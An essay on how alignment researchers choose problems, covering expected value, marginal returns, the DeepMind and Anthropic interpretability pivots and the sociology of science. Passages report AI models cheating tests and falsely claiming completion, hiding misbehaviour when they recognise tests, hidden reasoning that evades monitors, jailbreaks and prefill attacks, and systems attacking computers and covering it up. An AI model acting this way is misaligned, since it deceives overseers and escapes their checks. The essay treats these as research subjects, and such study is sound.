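# How alignment researchers choose problems, and how the methods can mislead

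## What is being chosen, and why is it hard to choose well?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 among researchers worried about controlling AI far more capable than people, and is now used for almost any effort to make a model behave better. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals that share the name. Under the first, an AI is aligned if it reliably does the tasks its developers and users give it. The second considers its effects on society, and counts an AI as misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends, such as the spread of misinformation. The third and oldest ideal is about preventing takeover, and requires that a future AI not pursue goals that would set it against human control.

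These ideals can conflict. Work that stops language models from making things up helps with reliability and misinformation. Someone worried about AI takeover may object to the same work because it makes models more competent without making their aims any safer. So anyone who picks an alignment problem has already chosen, perhaps without noticing, which failure the work should prevent.

Many options remain after that. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey from the research group Arb Research, sorts about 800 links into dozens of research agendas. They include decomposing a model's internal activity into readable concepts, having AIs debate one another so that a judge can get trustworthy answers, and developing a mathematical theory of what an agent is. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they admit that they mostly capture problems that somebody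 could already write a paper on. The survey therefore leaves out other options, mainly ideas that are still hard to describe.

### Levels of choice and kinds of chooser

Researchers choose what to work on at three levels: the research direction, the project and the experiment. A research direction is a line of work that someone pursues for months or years. It contains many projects, and each project is a series of experiments that the researcher chooses one at a time.

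Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the AI company's alignment team, can illustrate all three. One direction on the list is AI control, which means surrounding a model with enough safeguards that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A project within AI control would be to build a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect when the model is writing insecure code. Anthropic warns that a probe trained on artificial examples may fail on code the model writes of its own accord. The next experiment might therefore test for this failure, or the researcher might collect better examples first.

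Researchers call the trained intuition behind such open-ended decisions research taste. *TastyBench*, a project to measure it in language models, splits it into strategic taste, for choosing a problem, and tactical taste, for choosing how to approach it. A good strategic choice does not settle the tactical ones. In *Scientific Promise*, the philosopher of science Enno Fischer (2026) gives two reasons: most theoretical questions allow several different experiments, and an instrument or method often serves several questions at once, so it can be worth more than any one of them. For example, other teams can reuse a good test environment for AI agents long after the first project has ended.

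Who is choosing matters as much as the level. An individual researcher spends their own time and has particular skills and access to models and computing power. Fischer borrows a distinction from Dunja Šešelja and colleagues between an evaluative stance (this research would be good for the field) and a research directive (this person should do it). For example, a philosopher can think climate measurement is very worthwhile and still have no reason to take it up.

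When a team lead changes direction, several people have to change their work at once, and some of what they have built is lost. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the head of an interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, described moving the whole group to proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly.

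Funders choose among other people's proposals and can back many directions at once. A foundation that funds ten risky projects may have an excellent year if one succeeds, but a doctoral student who takes on a single project with the same odds usually ends up with a thesis about something that did not work. International bodies try to set priorities for everyone, as in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which arranges its priorities partly by the area of policy they would inform.

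### Why the feedback is poor

In many kinds of engineering, a bad choice shows up fairly soon. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI safety with car safety, where companies crash test cars, the results give a decent indication of what happens on real roads, and problems the tests miss lead to recalls. Teams working on AI capabilities get similar feedback when they train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again.

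Alignment researchers have no such loop for the outcome they care about most. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the true signal is whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, and nobody can safely place a dangerous AI where it could do serious harm and then watch. Researchers have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about how a deployed model would act, without a known answer to check that judgement against.

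Choosing well is hard partly because the systems of most concern do not exist yet. Anthropic's team says a central challenge is that its work has to start now but will matter in futures that AI has already transformed. Karnofsky compared the situation to studying human medicine on lab mice, because the AI systems of the time were too weak to show the deception that researchers wanted to study. That is no longer the case. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Researchers now have plenty of bad behaviour to study, but they still have no assurance that a remedy for these models will hold for much stronger ones.

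Success is also hard to recognize. Suppose a team changes how it trains a model and then catches the model deceiving people less often. Karnofsky lists three explanations: the model became more honest, it became better at deception, or it learned to deceive only where nobody would catch it. The same ambiguity exists on a larger scale. If no catastrophe happens, alignment research may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger, so researchers couldn't tell from that outcome whether the direction they chose was decisive or useless.

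A project can bring the usual signs of career success, such as users, citations and funding, while doing nothing to reduce AI risk. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, calls this "hidden failure". The essay treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, which is harder to observe than adoption. Effectiveness can be zero because the project addresses the wrong problem, because its solution would not work even if carried out well, or because it is poorly executed. It can also be negative. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky put the odds that ambitious work on AI does more good than harm at "worse than 51/49", meaning only slightly above even.

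Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through, which physicists abandoned after later experiments and theory. Repeated testing corrects such mistakes well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the worry is that one overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues also say that human judgement is systematically flawed and hard to check on some tasks, including dividing effort between research directions.

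This can be overstated. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, because experiments give quick feedback on it or formal methods apply. That seems right for single projects, where an experiment can show whether the probe catches the model's own insecure code. It helps less with choosing a direction, because the experiment doesn't show whether better probes lower the risk from future AI.

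Experienced researchers agree to some extent about which proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had researchers compare pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and then kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. They estimated human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs at 77%, where chance would give 50%. But these were favourable cases, after discussion and with the doubtful labels removed, and researchers who agree can still be wrong.

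### Believing a theory and pursuing it

Philosophers of science have a standard argument against working only on ideas with good evidence behind them, even when feedback is this poor. Paul Feyerabend pointed out that nobody can know how an idea will perform until somebody works on it, so a researcher who wants a guarantee could only get one by doing the research.

Larry Laudan's answer, in 1977, was to separate accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer uses the term pursuitworthiness for whatever makes a line of research worth the effort, and gives the example of stomach ulcers. When Barry Marshall and his colleague Warren first proposed that bacteria cause ulcers, most research favoured excess acid as the cause. A doctor had little reason to believe the new theory, but it was still well worth testing. Conversely,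 an accepted result can leave little worth pursuing. David Hilbert's work on the algebraic theory of invariants more or less finished the research programme by solving a long-standing problem.

In alignment, a researcher can therefore be right to spend a year on a direction they think will probably fail. By the same reasoning, a technique's success on today's chatbots is a weak reason to write another paper about it.

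It has proved harder to say what does make research pursuitworthy. Laudan proposed judging a research tradition by its rate of progress, meaning the number of problems it solves per unit of time. Fischer raises several difficulties with this. A new idea has no track record, and past progress may not continue. The verdict also depends on the period chosen: particle physics has found no new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, but it looks very successful over a century. A line of research can also stall because nobody is working on it, which matters a lot in a field as small and uneven as alignment.

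Jamie Shaw goes further and argues that all proposals in foundational science are equally viable, so choosing among them is a matter of taste. Shaw's evidence is that reviewers' scores somewhat predict a project's success over the first five years, but not beyond. Shaw exempts "urgent science", where practical or moral needs impose a deadline, as with a vaccine in a pandemic. Alignment seems mostly urgent, because other people's progress in AI sets the deadline, though its more mathematical directions look a lot like foundational science. Fischer doubts the distinction between urgent and foundational science, because foundational fields have deadlines too. If a line of work pauses for too long, it loses the people who know how to do it.

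### Expected value and marginal return

The other philosophical tradition treats the choice as an economic one. It goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that hypotheses arrive in a flood while testing each one costs time, energy and money. In Fischer's notation the pursuitworthiness of a research project R is

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R),

where C is the cost and EEG is the expected epistemic gain, the knowledge the project should yield on average. An expected value of this kind comes from multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

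Suppose two projects each take 2 units of effort. Project A has a 60% chance of a result worth 10, so its expected value after subtracting the effort is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. Project B has a 10% chance of a result worth 100, so its expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. B is the better choice even though it fails nine times in ten. But if B's true chance of success is 5%, its value drops to 3 and A is better. A is also better if B's chance of success is 10% but there is a 6% chance that the work backfires and does 100 units of harm, because B's value then drops to 2. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for an idea that nobody has tried, and hardly anyone can quantify the risk that it backfires.

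Fischer acknowledges these limits. The sum needs gains and costs in the same unit, a complete list of outcomes and a probability for each, and foundational research rarely supplies any of them. Researchers can still follow a more modest rule and prefer the project with the larger expected gain when costs are about the same, or the one that costs less when expected gains are the same.

Expected value alone does not account for how many people already work on a problem. Marginal return is what one more researcher or dollar adds, given those already at work. Suppose that one researcher in a popular direction would produce 10 units of progress, two would produce 16, three 19 and four 20. If the first researcher in an empty direction would produce 4 units, a newcomer adds more there than by joining three people in the popular direction, which adds only 1. The popular direction would still average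 5 units per researcher after the newcomer joined, so how well a direction is doing can be a poor guide to whether to join it. Marginal returns do not always shrink as people join. Some work produces nothing until a team reaches a certain size, so the third person can add more than the first.

### Three methods, and what it means for them to mislead

Weighted scoring rates each option on several criteria, then combines the ratings into one number using a weighted sum or a product. Three common criteria are importance (how much solving the problem would help), tractability (how much progress extra effort would make) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets now).

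Value-of-information reasoning means estimating how much better a decision should turn out if the chooser learns some fact first. A two-week pilot study is worth running if its result could change the choice and the expected improvement is worth more than two weeks of work.

Explore/exploit rules deal with repeated choices, where trying an unfamiliar option takes time away from the one that looks best now. They generally favour trying unfamiliar options while the horizon (the time left to use what is learned) is long.

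A method misleads when it picks a worse problem than the chooser's own information supports. For example, a researcher may know that three people have already taken the easy results in the popular direction, but the scoring sheet has no column for this, so the popular direction comes out on top. A method also misleads when it makes the field's combined choices worse, even if each choice looks sensible by itself. Twenty newcomers could each work out that the first person in the empty direction adds 4 units, and all move there in the same month. A disappointing result doesn't by itself show that the method misled anyone. Fischer distinguishes a project's worth as people can judge it beforehand from its worth in hindsight, and a researcher who takes project B on good estimates and ends up with nothing has had bad luck.

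## How do alignment researchers say they choose?

Researchers who explain how they pick problems usually describe working backward, working forward, or a mixture of the two. Working backward means starting from a theory of what would make advanced AI safe, finding what is missing, and working on part of it. Working forward means starting with a quick experiment that looks promising and asking afterwards what problem it might help with. Some organisations publish scoring tables, but the researchers below rely much more on argument, trial runs and other people's reactions.

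### Working backward

John Wentworth's 2021 essay *The Plan* works backward from the goal of building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth thought the field was too confused about more basic questions to build one: what human values are, how to tell whether a physical system contains an agent (something that pursues goals), and how to find out what a trained neural network is aiming at. Researchers couldn't answer many of these questions without a reliable way to find and measure high-level concepts, which Wentworth calls abstractions. They would need one, for example, to establish that a network contains no hidden agent, or that an AI's idea of a tree matches a person's. So Wentworth worked on abstraction, reasoning that a problem that blocks many others probably also blocks some that nobody has noticed yet.

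The obvious alternative is ordinary engineering, in which researchers measure something, change it and measure again. Wentworth agreed that researchers could invent measures of alignment, but doubted that better scores on them would bring anyone much closer to a safe AI, just as no reasonable amount of work on the range of gliders would get anyone to the moon. Suppose someone trains many networks, scores each for modularity (how far it divides into separate parts) and fits a curve to the scores. The curve will probably hold until an engineer builds a network unlike those, but an explanation of why modularity arises might still apply to the new one.

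Wentworth wanted to build things, including a "thermometer" for abstractions, because he thought that if a theory doesn't work in practice, the theorist is still confused.

Researchers who work backward from much the same goal can arrive at different problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had studied agents that make copies of themselves as a question about proof systems that prove things about their successors. It wanted an AI whose guarantees would survive when the AI rewrote itself. Wentworth treated the same problem as a simple model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms.

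Working backward also takes time. Wentworth's median estimate put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, 10 to 15 years away. The strategy would have changed much only if Wentworth had learned that AGI was 18 to 24 months away. In that case Wentworth would have spent a few more months on the theory and then applied it to interpretability. Wentworth also expected the alignment field, or at least Wentworth personally, to have a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years. Those five years have now passed. The 2025 survey sorted the field into dozens of agendas, so the field doesn't seem to share a roadmap, though that is little evidence of how far Wentworth has got.

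### Working forward

In the 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects*, the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez said he uses both procedures and argued that alignment researchers underrate working forward.

One of Perez's examples is situational awareness, which here means whether a model detects that it is being trained or tested. A model that does could behave well then and badly at other times. Perez had read a little about why people cared about the topic and had never ranked it against others, but thought of a question to ask a model, tried it, and got an interesting result. In cases like this, Perez writes up a day of experiments and the reasons for them, sends the document to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue.

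This works because each attempt takes only a few hours, so it doesn't matter much if an idea leads nowhere. Perez is wary of experiments that take more than a day, because they can't run overnight, and warier still when the first result needs a month of preparation. Some ideas are worth the preparation anyway. Perez's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which plausibly took OpenAI's alignment team many months of skilled work to set up.

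Working forward is also most effective on new topics. Perez said that each new generation of models brings easy discoveries, as GPT-3 did when few alignment researchers studied language models. Older topics, such as images that fool image classifiers, require more reading first. Researchers also can't use an experiment to decide what is worth demonstrating. Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of misbehaving model to make before Anthropic's "sleeper agents" project, which showed that safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden bad behaviour.

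Deadlines, by contrast, push researchers to choose problems from the top down. By the time of the interview, Perez was working on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because models would soon be capable enough for jailbreaks to do serious harm. Perez's team still chose among possible defences by trying them.

Perez advises researchers to decide when to stop a project mostly by comparing it with other projects they could do. Researchers often carry on with a project that makes some progress but never produces a clear result, because the work still seems useful. Even if the work is useful, that is a bad reason to continue when another project would be more useful. Perez once spent about a fifth of the working week getting contractors to write test questions for models, and each round took a week. Over one weekend, Perez had a language model write the questions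 instead. It worked so well that Perez dropped the other project, which had been taking up the rest of the week.

Perez doesn't recommend all of this to beginners. A junior researcher without a mentor may have no good direction to start from. Splitting time is also worse for them, because every project takes a fixed amount of time for reading, meetings and code. In Perez's rough numbers, a newcomer working 20 hours a week on a project produces close to nothing, and one working 30 produces about 10 hours of real work, so two half-time projects can produce almost nothing. Beginners can still ask people about alternatives, write one up in two pages, and pause the main project for a week to try it. Perez had also watched many juniors spend a month reading alignment arguments until every idea seemed to have a fatal critique, and thought more of them should run the experiment.

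One commenter on the interview called the method a recipe for mediocre projects. The commenter argued that researchers who take up whatever is quick and widely discussed will publish steadily, but that somebody else would have done much the same work without them. Perez replied that people who don't like the resulting research should ignore the advice. Perez thought some existing agendas were promising and so short of people that a fast team could double the amount of good work on them. Anyone who thinks the agendas are poor, or already get more effort than they deserve, should choose differently. The disagreement is largely about marginal return, which could easily differ from one agenda to the next.

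### Too concrete or too abstract

Both procedures can produce work that never reaches the problem. Someone working forward may spend years cataloguing the quirks of one language model and find that few of them carry over to its successors. Someone working backward may start with a general theory of algorithms and still be far from any real system when dangerous ones arrive. A bad starting point is serious because time is limited. Given long enough, a person who studied many different models would find general principles, and a theorist would eventually get to particular machines.

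Whether work is too concrete depends on what dangerous AI will look like. If it will be a stronger version of today's language models, a general theory of agents may come too late to help. If it will run on different principles, much of what people now learn about language models won't apply to it, and the theory may remain useful. This also limits the usual advice to play to one's strengths, since being more productive on an irrelevant problem contributes nothing to the relevant one.

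### Google DeepMind's pivot

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, the field's most ambitious goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 1 December 2025) explained why the team had stopped. Nanda gave the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* the next day.

One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 on. These are secondary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few concepts, ideally ones a person can recognise. The researchers tracked progress by how closely the rewritten version matched the original. The match improved, but they couldn't say how much a smaller error mattered, or how small it had to be. They learned more when they tried to use the tool. For example, they had predicted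 that a probe built on these concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as an internal signal for whether the model can recall facts about the person or thing in the question. That seemed useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting in.

The models had also changed. They now showed behaviour that safety researchers could previously only theorise about, and existing techniques worked poorly on long chains of written reasoning and on models that act over many steps.

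Under the new approach, a project starts with a theory of how it could help AGI go well. From this the team derives a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would matter if reached, and then a proxy task that tracks progress toward it. Nanda and colleagues check the proxy by asking whether success at it would convince you that you were closer to the North Star.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but researchers noticed that the model had become very good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team then compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to get a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to change its behaviour. This vector corresponded to "this is a test", and when the team subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared in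 roughly 8% of cases. The North Star here is to stop models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it.

The case also shows what the team means by comparative advantage, which is choosing problems where its skills give it an edge. Better data is often the simplest fix for a problem like this, but models can recognise text that another language model wrote, which rules out most easy ways of making a test look real. The team was used to altering a model's internals, so it could offer a different fix, even though the result wasn't a deeper understanding of the model. By the same logic, Nanda and colleagues would send a newcomer to reasoning models before sparse autoencoders, which many people have already studied.

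The team still allows projects that begin with curiosity, but aims for some sign of success within two weeks and advises researchers to extend that period no more than once unless they have found a proxy task. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, worked this way when they compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could continue these sentences fairly well once they had started, so perhaps training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to backtrack. The proxy task came last, as a test of this idea. They had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

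### Research taste

Lindsey's team relied much less on such limits. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team took an interesting question and tried things until it understood what was going on. One project began with only the question "What is the Assistant?", the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to that character. That gave them their first measurable task, which was to test whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey thought objective tasks were useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

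Nanda and colleagues attribute the success of Lindsey's team partly to research taste and partly to access. The team was among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, so it had a good chance of finding something wherever it looked. Nanda and colleagues doubt that many of their readers are in that position. A student working on a public model that hundreds of people have already examined probably needs the two-week limit more than Lindsey's team did.

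Researchers say they acquire taste mostly from other people. Perez claimed no special intuitions about alignment and partly credited working at Anthropic, where people gravitate toward certain kinds of problem and influence their colleagues to do the same. Some researchers who worked with Dan Hendrycks, whose views on safety are strong and controversial, learned a great deal by predicting how Hendrycks would respond. Perez also sends two-page proposals to people at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. The most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely.

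Nanda and colleagues say that curiosity-driven work demands more taste than work toward a set task. They advise researchers who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting to do some task-driven projects for practice, then return to exploring.

Newcomers who learn from colleagues pick up the colleagues' blind spots along with their judgement. Some of these blind spots may take longer to show up in alignment than they would in a field with quick feedback.

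### Anthropic's pivot

On 3 December 2026, a year after the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team also announced a change in priorities. Its main long-term agenda had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses more on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is still doing basic science, and is starting new work that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

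Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand for interpretability than with disappointment. People have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, and this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes monitors that look at a model's internal activity more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. To explain why, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are the natural people to ask.

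Nanda and colleagues planned for a much shorter period than DeepMind did. They wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the next two to five.

The second pivot is weaker confirmation of the first than it may seem, because the two leading teams that came to these similar conclusions were hardly independent. DeepMind's main example was Anthropic's work, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post. Both teams also work inside companies that build frontier models and have to decide whether each one is safe to release. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and say they have a lot of autonomy. Even so, a university group could accept every argument in both documents and still have good reason to work on something slower, particularly if many other groups are making the same change.

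### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect occurs when researchers study what they can measure and neglect what they need to know. The name comes from an old joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, although the keys fell somewhere else. Proxy tasks are prone to this effect almost by design, because they replace what researchers want to know with something easier to measure.

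Nanda and colleagues accept the danger and give an example. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. They tell researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies could fail, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops tracking the North Star. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pivot, objects that this advice doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had silently stopped tracking the North Star.

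That could easily have happened in the Sonnet 4.5 project. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't bring out the blackmail that another vector revealed. A team that had measured only what the model said about tests could have declared success too early. Lindsey's team kept experimenting, and deliberately avoided choosing vectors by how much misbehaviour they produced, since that would have spoiled the result it wanted to measure. The vector itself might also have carried some misaligned concept and caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues don't believe this happened, but say researchers have to check for it. A second measurement that nobody is trying to improve can therefore catch some drift, though it can't show whether the method will work on a future model.

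A commenter on the DeepMind post pressed this point. Researchers can extract secrets from current models by writing the opening words of an answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue, but future models may know the trick and resist it. The commenter would rather test methods on a model that researchers have deliberately made aware of such attacks, even if the set-up is artificial, and thought this might give the opposite answer about which methods work. DeepMind's side replied that artificial models are fine for testing one narrow thing but poor for exploration, and that a real model is better wherever it offers a good proxy. Both views seem right for the cases they address.

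The streetlight problem includes work that nobody starts as well as drift. Nanda and colleagues call it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, but say that nobody knows what those models will look like and that it is usually best to wait when the available proxies are this poor. Waiting can be sensible, because researchers may learn nothing from a bad proxy. But it uses up time, and the models Lindsey describes, which solve problems without writing out their reasoning, already pose a closely related difficulty.

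Another commenter objected to the whole style of reasoning. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argued, could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse had they considered only plans that could work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, that some of the field should do it, and that their own team disagrees about how much to do. But their argument is about where an additional researcher should work, and they expect curiosity-driven work to attract more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. They also admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, which weakens the case for moving people away from it.

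Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that researchers who seek full understanding of a network can get feedback too, not just the pragmatic camp. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, proposes measuring that understanding directly. For instance, researchers can look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, then disable everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 a circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures, which Gao takes as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve.

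This is real progress, but it too studies what is easy to study. The small circuits come from models that Gao's group trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, but hasn't shown it. Supporters of either approach can also accuse the other of measuring the wrong thing. Nanda and colleagues would judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, and by that standard a simpler circuit isn't yet a result. Gao answers that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning.

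The evidence behind a pivot can also change. One obstacle DeepMind cited was superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers must untangle them before studying anything. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata offers this argument as a working hypothesis, and DeepMind had other reasons for its decision, including the difficulty of models that act over many steps. Still, a team that left ambitious interpretability mainly because of superposition would have reason to reconsider.

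One reader of the DeepMind post remarked that you should look under the lamp first, because you'll find the keys faster if they're there. This makes sense only if you're prepared to stop looking there, so the two-week limit may matter as much as the choice of task.

### How far to trust these accounts

The DeepMind post describes the Sonnet 4.5 project in two ways. It uses the project as its model example of focused research, moving from the theory of change to the North Star and then to the proxy task. It also follows Lindsey's own account, in which the project began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in deployment. The first version is a good argument for why the project was worth doing, but it doesn't describe how the project came about.

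Other accounts are probably tidied in the same way. Nanda and colleagues call several of their project histories "stylised". Perez couldn't say how much of the work was top-down and how much bottom-up, or remember what had prompted the idea of having a model write the test questions. People also tend to ask for advice from researchers whose projects worked. Someone who followed the same procedure and failed is less likely to give an interview about it, so even an accurate account can't show how often the procedure succeeds.

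These documents are better evidence of what researchers consider a good reason, and of rules that others could try, such as Perez's rule of being suspicious of experiments that take more than a day. They are also worth believing when they go against the writer's interest. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of a year on sparse autoencoders when they wrote that they had made significant tactical errors and that proxy tasks would have revealed the errors sooner.

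## How do scientists in other fields choose problems?

In older sciences, people who study how scientists choose problems can check what those scientists say against decades of publications and grant applications. Most of this evidence comes from biomedicine, where public databases cover millions of papers.

Sociologists took up the question first. Harriet Zuckerman and Thomas Gieryn wrote about problem choice in the 1970s, and Busch and colleagues later surveyed agricultural scientists about their criteria. As in interviews, respondents may have reported the criteria they thought they ought to use. Other scholars described a conflict between two rewards. Scientists need steady output to keep their jobs, which favours small additions to established work, but they win lasting recognition for original work, which fails more often. Thomas Kuhn called this the "essential tension" in 1959. Pierre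 Bourdieu later described it as a conflict between succession and subversion, and Richard Whitley as one between relevance and originality. None of these accounts could establish how often scientists risk original work, or whether the risk is worth taking.

### Repeats, bridges and jumps

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to measure both in biomedical chemistry. Their preprint used 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, a database whose indexers list the chemicals each article deals with. The researchers linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and nearly 85 million links. An algorithm then grouped chemicals that often appear together into clusters, which roughly match subfields.

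Every link in a new article falls under one of five strategies. A jump brings in a chemical that is new to the network. A new consolidation is the first link between two known chemicals in the same cluster, and a new bridge is the first between known chemicals in different clusters. Repeat consolidations and repeat bridges are links that somebody had already published. A 2007 article, for example, made a new consolidation by showing that a short protein fragment protects neurons against the toxin kainic acid.

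Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Foster and colleagues accept that most of the possible links may be worthless, but conclude that scientists were passing up good opportunities. That is plausible, though nobody has counted the worthwhile links.

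The 85.8% figure also overstates how repetitive chemistry is, because it counts links rather than articles. An article that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 links, and its authors may have cared about only one of them.

Articles that used rarer strategies received more citations in their first three years, but the number also varied more. To see whether the risk was worth taking, Foster and colleagues sorted whole articles into repeat projects (nothing new), new projects (a new link but no new chemical) and jump projects (a new chemical). The expected number of citations from a strategy S is

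E(S) = p(S) × c(S),

where p(S) is the chance that the project ends in a publication and c(S) is the average number of citations if it does. The averages were 8.38 for repeat projects, 11.00 for new projects and 12.90 for jumps. So a jump breaks even if it succeeds 8.38 ÷ 12.90, or 65%, as often as a repeat. A new project has to succeed 76% as often.

Suppose four in five repeat projects end in a publication. A repeat project then gets 6.7 citations on average, and a jump has to succeed 52% of the time to match that. If jumps succeed only 40% of the time, they average about 5.2 citations.

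Foster and colleagues thought jumps were unlikely to succeed often enough to break even, and concluded that repeating is probably the best strategy for anyone who wants citations. This conclusion rests on their judgement, because their data contain only projects that ended in a publication. They could calculate the break-even success rate but could not observe the actual rate.

The missing failures also distort the shares of repeat projects and jumps. Imagine that chemists start 80 repeat projects, of which 64 succeed, and 20 jumps, of which 5 succeed. Jumps are then a fifth of what they attempt but only 7% of what they publish. Jumps are therefore rare in the literature partly because they often fail, so we can't tell from their rarity how timid chemists are. This simplified calculation also assumes that a failed jump yields nothing, though the chemist may still publish a paper about known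 chemicals from the work, and it ignores how long each kind of project takes.

Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists sometimes jump, even if repeating is the better bet, because they are gambling on an extraordinary success. They collected 241,176 articles by winners of 137 prizes, published in the 30 years before the award, and found more jumps and more new consolidations than in the literature as a whole. But the sample excludes scientists who gambled and didn't win a prize, so it can't show that gambling is a good way to win one. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the winners were more far-sighted or luckier. The published version, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) in the *American Sociological Review*, examines the same tension through Bourdieu's theory of science.

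In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Evans suggests two ways for institutions to encourage riskier research. They could reward whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or fund people instead of projects, so that each scientist can combine safe projects with risky ones.

### Why some genes get most of the attention

Scientists also tend to work where many others already do. In *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly Than Physicists?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2016) calculated an exponent for how strongly a topic's size attracts new papers. At 0, large and small topics attract equal numbers of new papers, and at 1, a topic with ten times as many papers attracts ten times as many new ones. The exponent was 0.92 in mathematics, 0.73 in physics, 0.64 in economics and 0.45 in biomedicine,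 excluding the top journals, where it was always lower. So a topic ten times as large attracts about eight times as many new papers in mathematics, and about three times as many in biomedicine. Li and colleagues had expected mathematicians to favor large topics less than other scientists do, because mathematicians often say they follow their own interests.

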